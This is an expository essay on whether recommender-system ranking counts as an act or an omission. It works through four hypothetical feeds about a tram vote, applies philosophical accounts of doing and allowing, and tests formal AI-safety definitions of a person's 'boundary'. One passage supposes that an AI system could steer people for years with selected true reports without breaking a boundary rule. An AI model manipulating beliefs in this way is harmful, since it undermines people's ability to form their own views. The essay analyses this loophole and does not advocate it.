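# Whether ranking and filtering by recommender systems is an act or an omission

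## What a feed does and what the question asks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or news reports, for each user of an online service. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe such systems as information filters between the people who make content and the people who consume it. The list shown to the user is called the feed. On X, formerly Twitter, the For You feed opens by default. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported in August 2026 that this feed's software selects posts partly by their predicted interest to the user, not only by time.

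A recommender system produces a feed by ranking, which sets the order of the items, and filtering, which determines which items can appear. Neither changes the items themselves, so a feed can contain only true reports and still give its reader a lopsided picture. Suppose someone has chosen the reports to shift what the reader believes or does. One could say that the platform has done something to the reader, or that it told the reader several true things and merely failed to mention others, as every newspaper does daily. The dispute is over which description is right and how much the difference matters.

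### How a feed is made

The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no single model can evaluate all of them each time a user opens the app. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, attribute the standard design to this problem. The software retrieves a manageable set of candidates and then ranks only those, so retrieval determines much of what a user can see. *Decision4Rec* (2026), a paper on recommenders built from several agents, took the top 30 candidates from a trained recommender and checked whether they included the item that the user chose next. They did for only 11.9 to 23.4% of users, depending on the domain. For the rest, reordering the list could not have brought that item to the top.

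X was the first very large platform to publish much of its recommender code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a single post, a reply by a paying subscriber whom the viewer did not follow, through the version X released in 2025. When a user opens For You, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. This reply came in through a service that merges about 35 sources beyond the accounts the viewer follows. It then had to pass filters that drop duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. X can also switch on filters that run after scoring and remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent content.

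The system scores items between the two sets of filters. In general, the score is a function s(u, i, c) that estimates the value of recommending item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the device. De Pasquale and colleagues explain the method that dominated the field for years. It gives each user and each item a vector, a list of about 20 to 100 numbers fitted to past behaviour. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, s(u, i) = p_u · q_i, which the software computes by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Current systems use larger neural networks, but many still place users and items in a shared space and look for items close to the user.

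X's software predicts each kind of reaction separately. The 2025 version estimated 15 probabilities per post, for a like, a reply, a repost and so on, and combined them in a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k, and w_k is its weight. X has since changed the prediction model to what X (2026) describes as a transformer based on Grok, but it has kept the sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about how much each reaction is worth.

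That judgment alone can reverse the order of two posts. In 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, according to Li and Gao. Social Media Today put a copied link at about 20 points, or 40 times a like, which implies that a like still counts for about 0.5. Suppose the model gives the first post a 2% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like, and the second a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Counting only these two reactions, the first post scores 0.37 and the second 0.335 under the old weights. Under the new weights they score 0.20 and 0.25, so the posts swap places even though the user, the posts and the forecasts are the same.

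Engagement optimisation means ordering items by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies or similar behaviour, and platforms choose which behaviour to count. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube moved from click-through rate (how often people click on a video when shown it) to watch time. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature, and both may be true. One is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that viewers had found something worth finishing. The other is that watch time converts directly into advertising. Both measures track what the user does. Such a formula has no term for what the user comes to believe, though adding one is mathematically possible.

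The software adjusts each post's score after computing the weighted sum. Under the default settings, the reply in the audit lost a quarter of its score because the viewer did not follow the account that posted it, and a quarter of the remainder because it was a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original. Another factor spreads places in the feed among different authors. The software then sorts the posts and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists diversity, fairness and revenue among the aims that platforms pursue at this last stage.

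The user's response becomes training data for the next round. Users can react only to what they have seen, so a missing click may mean lack of interest or lack of exposure, and items near the top attract attention whatever their relevance. De Pasquale and colleagues call these effects exposure bias and position bias. Users also partly shape their own feeds, which makes it harder to say who did what. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as marking a post as uninteresting, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that a user could therefore improve a feed by spending a little time giving such feedback.

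Outsiders can check more of X's ranking than they could a year ago. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release set all 30 ranking weights to zero by default and left out the values X used. The August 2026 release included weights, but Kumari reports that X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Someone who suspects a feed of favouring one side of a vote would want to see both the weights and those systems.

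### Four feeds about a tram line

In a simplified example, a city will vote on a tram line. There are 40 true reports about it, 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable. One describes how a similar line shortened journeys elsewhere, and another describes how the cost estimate has risen. The feed has ten places.

| Feed | How it picks the ten | Aim of the rule | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random draw | A draw that ignores content | A mix, with five favourable on average |
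| B | The operator selects favourable reports | More support for the line | Ten favourable reports |
| C | Highest predicted clicks | More clicks | Ten favourable reports, because they get more clicks |
| D | Newest first | The latest posts on top | Ten favourable reports, because supporters post more often |

Feeds B, C and D show the same ten reports in the same order. This stipulation is artificial, but it holds the content fixed so that the feeds differ only in purpose and process. The operators of C and D have no view about the tram. A reader who does not know which of the three feeds they are seeing will get the same impression from each.

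A small gap in click rates is enough to produce this result in Feed C. If the tenth most clickable favourable report has a predicted click rate of 5.1%, and the most clickable unfavourable one has 5.0%, favourable reports take every place. De Pasquale and colleagues argue more generally that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility, and that better prediction does not fix this. Unfavourable reports that are not shown also get no clicks, so the system cannot learn from clicks whether it has underrated them.

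In Feed D the imbalance comes from the people who post. Supporters keep sharing the favourable reports, so the ten most recent posts are theirs, although just as many unfavourable reports exist. X uses a factor that spreads places among authors, which might reduce the imbalance, but a pure newest-first rule has no such factor.

Feed A's random selection does not guarantee balance either. About 28% of draws split evenly, and about 73% split no worse than six to four. One draw in 4,588 consists of ten favourable reports, so in a large city a few readers of Feed A could see just what readers of Feed B see.

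An engineer could build Feed B by filtering out the 20 unfavourable reports before scoring, or by keeping all 40 as candidates and giving heavy weight in the score to each report's predicted effect on support for the tram. The outcome is the same either way, because the feed has only ten places and a report ranked eleventh does not appear. It would be odd if the moral description of Feed B depended on which method the engineer chose.

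### Act, omission and baseline

An act brings an outcome about, and an omission fails to prevent an outcome that one could have prevented. Philosophers also speak of doing and allowing, and they disagree about what the difference is. Cutting articles out of a neighbour's newspaper is an act, while failing to share a second newspaper with them is an omission, but the neighbour may end up equally uninformed either way.

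Feed B resembles both cases. The operator chose a rule, ran it and put ten reports on a screen, which resembles the case with the scissors. But the reader never had the other 30 reports, so the operator took nothing away from the reader. Any feed can be described both ways, because a feed with ten places and 40 candidates cannot show one report without leaving out another.

What a feed changed depends on the baseline, which can be another feed or no feed at all. Compared with no feed, Feed B gave the reader ten true reports and took none away. Compared with the full list, it withheld 30 reports, 20 of them unfavourable. Compared with Feed A, it replaced an average of five unfavourable reports with favourable ones. Compared with Feed D, it changed nothing, so anyone who treats newest-first as the natural state of a feed would have to conclude that an operator who set out to sway a vote did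 not change what anybody read.

The classification matters most under a rule that forbids acts against a person but imposes no duty to help. Such a rule forbids coercing a stranger but does not require anyone to keep the stranger informed. Some AI safety proposals use a rule of this kind, under which an AI system must not breach a person's boundary, the line between the person's inside and the surroundings. The rule can forbid choosing ten favourable reports if that choice is an act against the reader. If it is only a failure to show more, the rule does not apply, and a system could steer people for years with true reports without breaking it.

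On the opposite reading, every selection counts as an act against the reader. Feeds C and D would then break the rule, and the random draw probably would too, so nobody could run a feed. A rule based only on outcomes would avoid this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the distinction between acts and omissions. But it would have to treat B, C and D alike, since they have the same effect on the same reader, and many people will feel that B is different.

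### Whether the platform acts, wrongs the user or answers for the effects

People arguing about feeds often conflate three questions: whether the platform acts, whether the act wrongs the user, and whether the platform is responsible for the effects. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether the platform acts is a question about conduct. In an everyday sense, even the operator of Feed A does something, since somebody had to write the draw and switch it on, and the people who lowered X's reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 certainly did too. This doesn't yet show that they acted against anyone. A spam filter, for example, removes messages on purpose, and most people are glad of it.

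Whether an act wrongs the user depends on other things, such as what the operator intended, what the user had agreed to and what the user had reason to expect. It need not depend on whether the act achieves its aim. Suppose a reader of Feed B has already voted by post. The ten reports cannot change that vote, but the reader may still have a complaint about an operator who tried to manage what they knew.

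Someone can be responsible for an effect without having acted, as when a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown and does nothing. The law can also give platforms duties to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer set out, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and mitigate the systemic risks they create, including risks to elections, and the Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. For a platform under such a duty, "we only failed to show the other reports" is a poor defence. A platform can also act and still share responsibility with others. The supporters who keep posting helped determine what Feed D shows, and the readers who click helped shape Feed C.

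Several combinations of views are therefore possible. Someone could hold that the operators of B, C and D all act, that only the operator of B wrongs the reader, and that the operators of B and C should both be accountable for what happens at the vote. Someone else could deny that any of the three operators does anything to the reader and still want a law that makes them all accountable for a distorted result.

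## Philosophical accounts of doing and allowing, applied to ranking

Philosophers developed their tests for doing and allowing from cases of killing and letting die. In each case, the agent could have prevented a harm, and the test must determine whether the agent did the harm or only allowed it. In the tram feeds, the possible harm is the lopsided impression that a reader gets from ten favourable reports. The tests apply in the same way if that impression is a neutral outcome.

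An agent's motive does not determine whether the agent does something or allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* lists several questions that people confuse with this one, including whether the agent intended the outcome and whether the agent could easily have prevented it. A driver who fatally hits a pedestrian without noticing has killed someone, while a relative who watches a child drown in order to inherit has intentionally let the child die. So the operator of Feed B could want to win the vote and still merely allow something, and the operators of C and D could do something to the reader without having any view about trams.

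### Starting a sequence or letting it run

The modern debate goes back to Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which distinguishes two ways of allowing something to happen. A person can refrain from stopping something already under way, such as a leak from a tap, or remove an obstacle, such as a plug holding back water.

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot contrasts allowing a harm with being the agent of it, by which she means originating or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it. She imagines people in a jeep hurrying to save five others from the tide. They may drive on when they hear of a sixth person in some other danger, but they may not run over someone trapped on the road, although one dies and five live in both cases. She argues that people have rights against interference and separate rights to goods or services, and that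 it usually takes more to override a right against interference.

Feed B looks like a sequence that the operator started, because no tram reports were on their way to this reader until the operator's rule picked ten. In Feed D the supporters were already posting, but without the feed their posts would have stayed on a server and this reader would not have seen them. The operator might compare Feed D to the leaking tap, but it is more like pulling out a plug, which Foot still counts as a way of allowing.

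Feed C is harder to place. Other people's clicks came first, which suggests that the sequence was already under way. But the operator's rule was needed to turn a tiny gap in predicted clicks into ten places for one side and none for the other, and the missing reports then cannot get the clicks that would bring them back. Foot also counts sustaining a sequence as agency, so Feed C could belong with B even though nobody at the platform cares about trams.

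Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, considers Foot's account the most promising but incomplete. In a case she takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace, but one day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has let the neighbour die, although it would be odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when he left. Woollard concludes that timing can't be what matters. The sequence has to be independent of the agent in the right way, and Foot never explains what that way is. That independence is in dispute in Feed D, because the supporters decide how often to post but might post less on a platform that buried their posts.

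Leaving something out can sometimes count as doing rather than allowing. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) suggests that the actor starts a very short sequence by his omission. A page that promised all the day's tram reports but showed only half of them would resemble the absent actor, more so than a feed that makes no such promise.

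### Counting the ways

In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett looks for a test that doesn't rely on sequences. He distinguishes what happens because someone did something from what happens because they didn't. He prefers this distinction to the one in ordinary verb pairs such as killing and letting die. Another pair he lists, misleading and letting go astray, applies well to a feed.

In *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, Sepielli states the test in terms of the number of ways the agent could have moved her body. She did the harm if few of those movements would have led to the victim being harmed when and how he was, and she allowed it if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because most other movements would have left it alive. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car lets it die, because most movements would have left it there.

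For Feed B, suppose that the ways of behaving are the ways of choosing ten reports from 40:

C(40, 10) = 847,660,528

The number that contain only favourable reports is:

C(20, 10) = 184,756

That is one in 4,588, the same odds as for Feed A's random draw. (Counting different orders separately multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same.) Few of the available choices would have produced ten favourable reports, so the operator made it happen. The operators of C and D showed the same ten reports, and if they had the same options, they made it happen too.

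The verdict is less secure than the arithmetic, because it depends on how one describes the outcome and what one counts as an option.

| Outcome for the reader | Options counted | Share leading to the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten favourable reports | Every choice of ten | 1 in 4,588 | Made |
| More favourable than unfavourable reports | Every choice of ten | 36% | Made |
| No report on the rising cost estimate | Every choice of ten | 75% | Allowed |
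| No unfavourable report | Half the weight on choices of ten, half on switching the feed off | 50.01% | Allowed |
| Ten favourable reports | The four rules, A to D | About 3 in 4 | Allowed |

Of all the possible selections of ten reports from the 40, three quarters leave out the report on the rising cost estimate. By Bennett's test, the operator therefore merely allowed the reader to miss it, and the same is true of each of the other 19 unfavourable reports taken singly. But missing all 20 is the same event as seeing ten favourable reports, which the operator made happen. An operator who answered complaints one report at a time would therefore look innocent each time, despite having made the reader miss all 20.

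The verdict of Bennett's test also depends on how one counts the option of switching the feed off. If it is simply one more option beside the 847,660,528 choices, the verdict doesn't change. But one could first divide the operator's behaviour into running a feed and not running one, and give each half equal weight. A reader with no feed sees no unfavourable reports in it, so the share of options with that outcome becomes ½ + ½ × 1/4,588, or 50.01%, which is just over half, and the verdict flips. Bennett's test has no rule for choosing between these weightings. The flip also depends on describing the outcome as the reader not seeing unfavourable reports. If the outcome is instead described as the reader seeing ten favourable reports, switching the feed off doesn't produce it.

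The problem gets worse if we count bodily movements, as the test literally requires. On the day an engineer launches Feed B, almost anything else the engineer could do would leave it unlaunched, so the engineer counts as making the outcome happen. The next day the software runs by itself, whether the engineer goes to lunch, answers email or sits still, so the engineer now counts as allowing the outcome.

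Quinn attacked Bennett's test with a similar case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett's test implies that Henry kills Bill by keeping still. Bennett replied that people can do harm by keeping still, for instance by staying seated on the chest of someone who can't breathe. His reply seems right, and it suggests that an operator who never touches the software can't defend themselves by saying they did nothing.

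Bennett did not think the distinction mattered morally. He thought it mattered how easily someone could have avoided the harm, and the number of alternatives is at best a rough guide to that. The operator of B could have avoided the harm very easily, since 240,374,016 of the possible choices split five and five. The operator of C would have lost a few clicks by avoiding it.

### Software that acts for its operator

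Quinn's account covers actions by objects, which makes it useful for a ranking system that, once running, looks like something the operator merely fails to stop. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or that of an object acting for them.

Quinn imagines a passenger on a train heading towards drowning people whom the passenger wants to save. Someone is tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run in order to reach the drowning people. Quinn holds that the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train serves as the passenger's agent. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded somebody else stopping it, the passenger would only be letting the person die.

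The passenger wants to arrive and has no wish to crush anybody. Similarly, the operator of C wants clicks, and sorting by clicks brings up the ten favourable reports as a side effect. Quinn's account therefore groups C with B. How it classifies D depends on why the operator keeps the newest-first rule. An operator who wants posts in that order uses the software to get it. One who has never got round to changing an old default, and would not mind if a colleague did, only allows the result. Two identical feeds could be classified differently because of what their operators would have minded, which outsiders will find hard to check.

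Woollard relays Bennett's objection that Quinn never explains what makes something an action. Leaving out the cost report is both a failure to show it and the action of giving its place to another report. Without an independent way to choose between these descriptions, anyone applying Quinn's account will reach whichever answer they started with.

Quinn also gave a reason why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If others may injure someone whenever they stand to gain more than that person loses, then the person has no real say over their own body, and it is not theirs in any important sense. Using this argument against Feed B requires the further claim that people have a comparable say over how others influence their beliefs. That claim is plausible for a drug that alters memory but much less plausible for a choice of headlines, since people routinely change our beliefs by talking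 to us, without asking first.

### Whose protection the missing reports were

Suppose the platform had run Feed A until the campaign began and then switched to Feed B. The switch removed the unfavourable reports that had been protecting readers from a lopsided view. Foot is usually read as holding that removing a barrier is always a way of allowing. Quinn's account classes it as a doing, since the removal is an action. Jeff McMahan argued that neither view fits every case.

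Woollard discusses a pair of McMahan's cases in which someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put in place. In one, the person's enemy removes the net. In the other, the firefighter moves it to catch two other people. McMahan suggests that the enemy does harm, while the firefighter only allows it. On his account, removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if the agent provided the barrier and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet in operation. In such cases, the agent stops giving help that is still in progress.

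By this test, the switch from A to B counts as allowing, because the platform supplied the balanced mix and had to keep supplying it. This is surprisingly lenient toward an operator who rigged a feed before a vote, but it covers only the removal. The operator also filled the empty places with favourable reports, and McMahan's condition provides no excuse for that.

A reader who had arranged their own protection has a stronger complaint. Suppose this reader follows three accounts that oppose the tram line, and the platform keeps those accounts' posts out of the feed. The opponents wrote the posts and the reader chose to receive them, so the platform now looks more like the enemy who took away somebody else's net, even though the reader still depended on it to deliver the posts.

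A weakness of McMahan's pair is that the motives differ, since the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is trying to save lives. Woollard's version keeps the motive fixed and changes only who owns the net. A man takes a net to save his wife from a nearby fire. He does harm if the net belongs to the person who is falling, but if it is his own, he merely refuses to let someone else use it.

Woollard's fuller account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, uses "substantial facts", which are facts suited to form part of a causal sequence. An agent does harm if a complete chain of substantial facts runs from the agent to an effect on what belongs to the victim. An absence is normally just a background condition, but the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim can count as part of the chain.

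In Feed B, a rule picks the reports, a screen displays them, and the reader reads them and forms a lopsided view of the tram. The missing reports also matter, because someone who had read all 40 reports would not have a lopsided view, and neither would someone who had read none. But one complete causal chain is enough for doing harm, so Woollard's account probably classifies Feed B that way. The same goes for Feeds C and D, because their software displayed the same reports on the same screen.

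If the complaint is only about the missing reports, the answer depends on whether a place in the feed belongs to the platform or the reader. Subscriptions give the reader some claim, but nobody has settled how strong it is. According to the encyclopedia, Woollard (2023) thinks that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions not yet established.

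### The case for an omission and the case for an act

Someone defending the operator of Feed B might first deny any duty to show the report on rising costs. In Foot's terms, showing it would have been aid, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to interfere. Her example of a scarce drug supports this defence. One patient needs the whole supply, and five others each need a fifth of it. Doctors who treat the five have weighed aid to them against aid to the one patient, whom they have not injured.

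But another of Foot's cases counts against Feed B. Suppose we are about to give food to a beggar, then withhold it because researchers need bodies. We would be letting the beggar die, but we would also be aiming at the death, and Foot suggests we are inclined to see this as a breach of the duty not to injure. The operator of B withholds the unfavourable reports because they would make the reader harder to persuade, while the operators of C and D have no such aim. This difference can explain why B seems worse than C and D, whether all three operators act or none does.

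The defender could add that the reader can still find the missing reports with a search. This reduces the harm, and it may reduce how much the operator has to answer for, but it doesn't change what the operator did. Someone who poisons a person has still poisoned them even if there is an antidote in the cupboard. The reader would also have to suspect that a report on rising costs existed before looking for it. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, cite an estimate that the average internet user spends over six and a half hours a day online, and argue that there is now so much content that people need recommender systems to act effectively at all. If so, being able to reach a report in principle is of little use to the reader.

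Other people wrote all ten reports, but none of them decided to show this reader these ten and nothing else. This weakens another argument for calling the platform a bystander, which is that other people wrote what it showed. Courts hear a version of this argument when they decide whether a recommendation is the platform's own act. The argument has more force in Feed D, because the supporters' posting largely determined the selection.

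Critics of platforms cannot show that leaving out a report is an act just by pointing out that places in a feed are scarce. Showing one report does displace another, and Schuster and Lazar worry that popular but trivial content crowds out content that matters more. But the drug was also scarce, and the doctors acted in treating the five patients while only allowing the sixth to die. Similarly, the operator acts in showing ten reports but may only allow the reader to miss the rest.

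Another argument is that software produces a new feed at each visit, so the platform has no existing list to leave alone. But Foot writes that a respirator that someone had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as the respirators hospitals already have. How often the software runs seems equally unimportant.

The feed's effect on the reader's attention makes a better case for calling ranking an act. Schuster and Lazar describe recommender systems as directing attention, and hold that people can direct attention well or badly in what they attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. The ten minutes a reader spends reading about shorter journeys are an event that the feed helped to bring about, whereas a missing report is an absence. Michael Randall Barnes calls platforms "constitutive intermediaries", which fits this argument because such an intermediary helps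 to make the exchange between writer and reader what it is, while a cable only carries it.

This argument applies to every feed, including the random draw, so it can't show that the operator of B did anything worse than the others. Schuster and Lazar also object that people who let software direct their attention lose practice at doing it themselves, even when the software picks the right things. They acknowledge that their evidence for such effects is indirect and correlational. The claim that ranking directs attention doesn't depend on that evidence, since the purpose of ranking is to put some items in front of people and not others.

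### Some order is unavoidable

A feed with ten places has to leave some reports out, so a platform could argue that leaving them out is not something it does to anyone.

Foot's best-known example tests this argument. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track with five workers or a track with one, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Foot says the driver would kill the one worker rather than merely allow a death. But the driver also has a duty not to injure the five, she says, and because it is impossible to keep both duties, the driver should do the least injury possible. The driver would have no excuse for steering at the five, even though the tram must hit somebody.

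So although the platform had to make some selection, it could have made a different one. The operator of B could have used any of the 240 million even splits. The operators of C and D chose a rule rather than individual reports, but they could have chosen another rule or limited how many places one side could take. The drawback of such a limit is that someone has to label the reports as favourable or unfavourable and decide what counts as balance.

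Taken alone, this reply proves too much, because the random draw's selection of ten reports for a reader was avoidable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of this difficulty, due to Mogensen and MacAskill (2021). Everything people do may have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently be as passive as possible. By that reasoning, a platform would have to avoid running a feed at all.

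One way to resolve this is to ask what a reader could have expected beforehand. Feed A is as likely to favour opponents of the tram as supporters, and it gives each reader only a tiny chance of seeing ten favourable reports. Feed B makes this certain. Feeds C and D also make it more likely, but their operators might not know this until they look at the results, after which leaving the rule unchanged is also a decision.

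### What depends on the baseline

The operator of B has one more defence, which is that Feed D would have shown the reader the same ten reports.

A case by Frances Howard-Snyder, which Woollard discusses, shows the limit of this defence. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan still killed him. Woollard concludes that someone can do harm without making the difference to whether it happens. This counts against Bennett's test, under which Sassan only allowed the death, since most of his options led to it. It also means that having Feed D in reserve doesn't make Feed B an omission, though comparing B with D is still the right way to estimate how many votes B changed.

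The baseline matters more when the dispute is about what the reader lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. For a feed, not intervening could mean showing nothing or leaving posts in the order people wrote them. Colombo (2018) objects that Kamm's confidence in this baseline depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing.

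Wording can also move the baseline without anyone noticing. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose the same plan when told that 400 would die. "The platform gave the reader ten reports" and "the platform withheld 30 reports" likewise describe the same feed as a gain or a loss. Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that moral appraisal also affects whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing, so those who dislike the motive behind Feed B may be quicker to call it an act.

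Kamm's own account of letting die helps to apply the baseline more carefully. On this account, a person who is let die loses only the life they would have had with the agent's help. If the baseline is no feed at all, the missing reports fit this description, because the reader has lost only what the platform would have supplied. The reader's lopsided view does not fit, because a reader who knew nothing about the tram would not have formed it without the feed. So even on the baseline most favorable to the platform, the operator of B did more than leave the reader uninformed. If the baseline is instead a feed with every post from the accounts the reader follows, any of those posts that the platform removed also count against it.

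## Formal definitions of a person's boundary and what they say of a feed

A rule that forbids AI systems from breaching a person's boundary needs a definition of that boundary precise enough for software to check. Some AI safety researchers have tried to write one mathematically. Ideally, such a definition would settle whether ten favourable tram reports intrude on a reader, without first requiring agreement on a baseline.

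### Intact boundaries as a minimum duty

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wants to use this rule in his Open Agency Architecture, a plan for making powerful AI safe. He had about £50 million from the UK government for the plan in early 2024, according to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with him on the forum LessWrong. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), by a writer who uses the name Chipmonk, gives the reasoning behind the rule. Teaching an AI system everything that people value looks very hard, so the first powerful systems might learn only the small part of morality that keeps people safe.

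In 2022 Dalrymple imagined a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees basic security and does nothing else. It would score the world by how the worst-treated citizen fares, counting boundary violations as negative and their absence as zero. Shortfalls in access to natural resources would also count. Under such a score, a feed that intruded on one reader could not make up for it by benefiting others, however many there were.

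One can protect a person's boundary without knowing their preferences, just as one can leave a bacterium's membrane intact without knowing what the bacterium prefers, if it prefers anything. Andrew Critch, who worked out the mathematics, expects very different parties to agree more easily on boundaries than on preferences, because boundaries can be defined through causation and information alone. A recommender system guesses from clicks what a reader wants. A boundary rule would be convenient for a feed because it would not require anyone to guess whether the reader wants, for example, balanced news about trams.

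The rule's supporters acknowledge that it covers only part of safety. An AI system that followed it could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

### Infiltration through a Markov blanket

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts. For someone reading about the tram, they are:

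- V, the inside, which Critch calls the viscera and which includes the reader's beliefs
- P, the passive boundary, or perception, such as the state of the reader's eyes
- A, the active boundary, or action, such as the thumb that scrolls
- E, the environment, which includes the phone, the platform's servers and everyone else.

P and A together form a Markov blanket if the inside and the environment affect each other only through them. Critch calls the blanket directed because P carries influence inwards and A carries it outwards. No real blanket is perfect, so he measures how much gets past it. The inward leak, called infiltration, is:

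Infil = Agg_t I( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given knowledge of", and Agg combines the results for different times, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration therefore measures how much knowing the environment helps predict a person's next thoughts and actions when one already knows their current thoughts, actions and perceptions. A virus that enters the body unnoticed produces infiltration, because nothing in the person's perceptions accounts for the fever that follows.

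Mutual information without the conditions after the bar can't distinguish a feed from ordinary sight. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a reader gets Feed B or its mirror image, which has ten unfavourable reports, and the reader always comes away with the matching impression. The reader's impression then gives one bit of information about the toss. Someone who looks out of the window on a day when rain and dry weather are equally likely also gains one bit.

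Adding Critch's conditions reduces both figures to zero, because once we know what the reader's eyes have taken in, neither the coin nor the weather helps predict what the reader will think next. This is the right result for the window, since a definition that counted looking outside as an intrusion would be useless. But the same conditions also mean that Feed B doesn't count as an intrusion.

Plain mutual information can even rank the feeds in the wrong order. Feed A draws one of 847,660,528 equally likely sets of ten reports, so a reader who remembers all ten shares about 29.7 bits with the server. If the operator of B always shows the same ten, and nothing else could have happened, the mutual information for B is zero. The coin example gave one bit only because the mirror image was also possible. The measure depends on which possible histories are included and how likely each is assumed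 to be.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), also by Chipmonk, equates boundary violations with infiltration. Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments that it doesn't help much to know an attacker can hijack you only through channels you left open. In Feed B, the open channel is the reader's eyesight.

Another part of Critch's definition might cover more cases. It requires a living system to keep making decisions that preserve it as a decision-maker. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it if Bailey's own decision rule keeps working and leads Bailey to open its membrane. Someone who opens an app and weighs ten reports in their usual way is in Bailey's position. The case would be different if years of such feeds changed how the person weighs reports,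 a possibility that models of preference change address.

### Dalrymple's piercing test

In January 2024 Dalrymple gave another test, in the comments on Chipmonk's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). He starts from an abstract causal model, a simplified description of how people and their surroundings affect each other. An action pierces a boundary if it makes this model predict worse than it would have without the action. He judges its predictions against those of the best model that has the same parts but lets influences cross the boundary anywhere.

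Let M be the model in which the outside reaches a person only through the senses, and M⁺ the less restricted one. The test is then:

gap = prediction error of M − prediction error of M⁺

An action pierces the boundary if the gap is larger with the action than without it. Suppose someone drugs a reader's coffee so that any proposal sounds good to the reader. M, which covers only what the reader sees and hears, will predict the reader's opinions badly. M⁺ can include an arrow from the coffee to the brain, so it will predict them better, and the gap will grow. Shocking news may also make a person harder to predict, but for both models, so the gap need not change.

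Another commenter had put seven cases to Chipmonk, and Dalrymple answered them all.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Food and clean water need separate, positive goals |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Omitting a helpful action has no counterfactual impact |
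| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone free food they would have bought | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will take because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that the offer did not corrupt |
| Showing them that advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether its effect resembles that of typical human interactions |

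Someone asked whether he was sure about the cure even if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent that violation. He did not answer in the thread.

These verdicts don't follow the distinction between acts and omissions. Destroying someone's food is an act by almost any account, and the person may starve, but Dalrymple thinks it leaves the boundary intact. So even if Feed B passes his test, its operator can't conclude that they merely omitted something.

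### The four feeds under the test

Omitting the 30 reports resembles withholding the cure. The operator of B could have shown the report on rising costs but didn't, and by Dalrymple's reasoning, leaving out something helpful is definitely not a violation. Feed C resembles the bad trade, since its operator exploits readers' existing preference for favourable reports.

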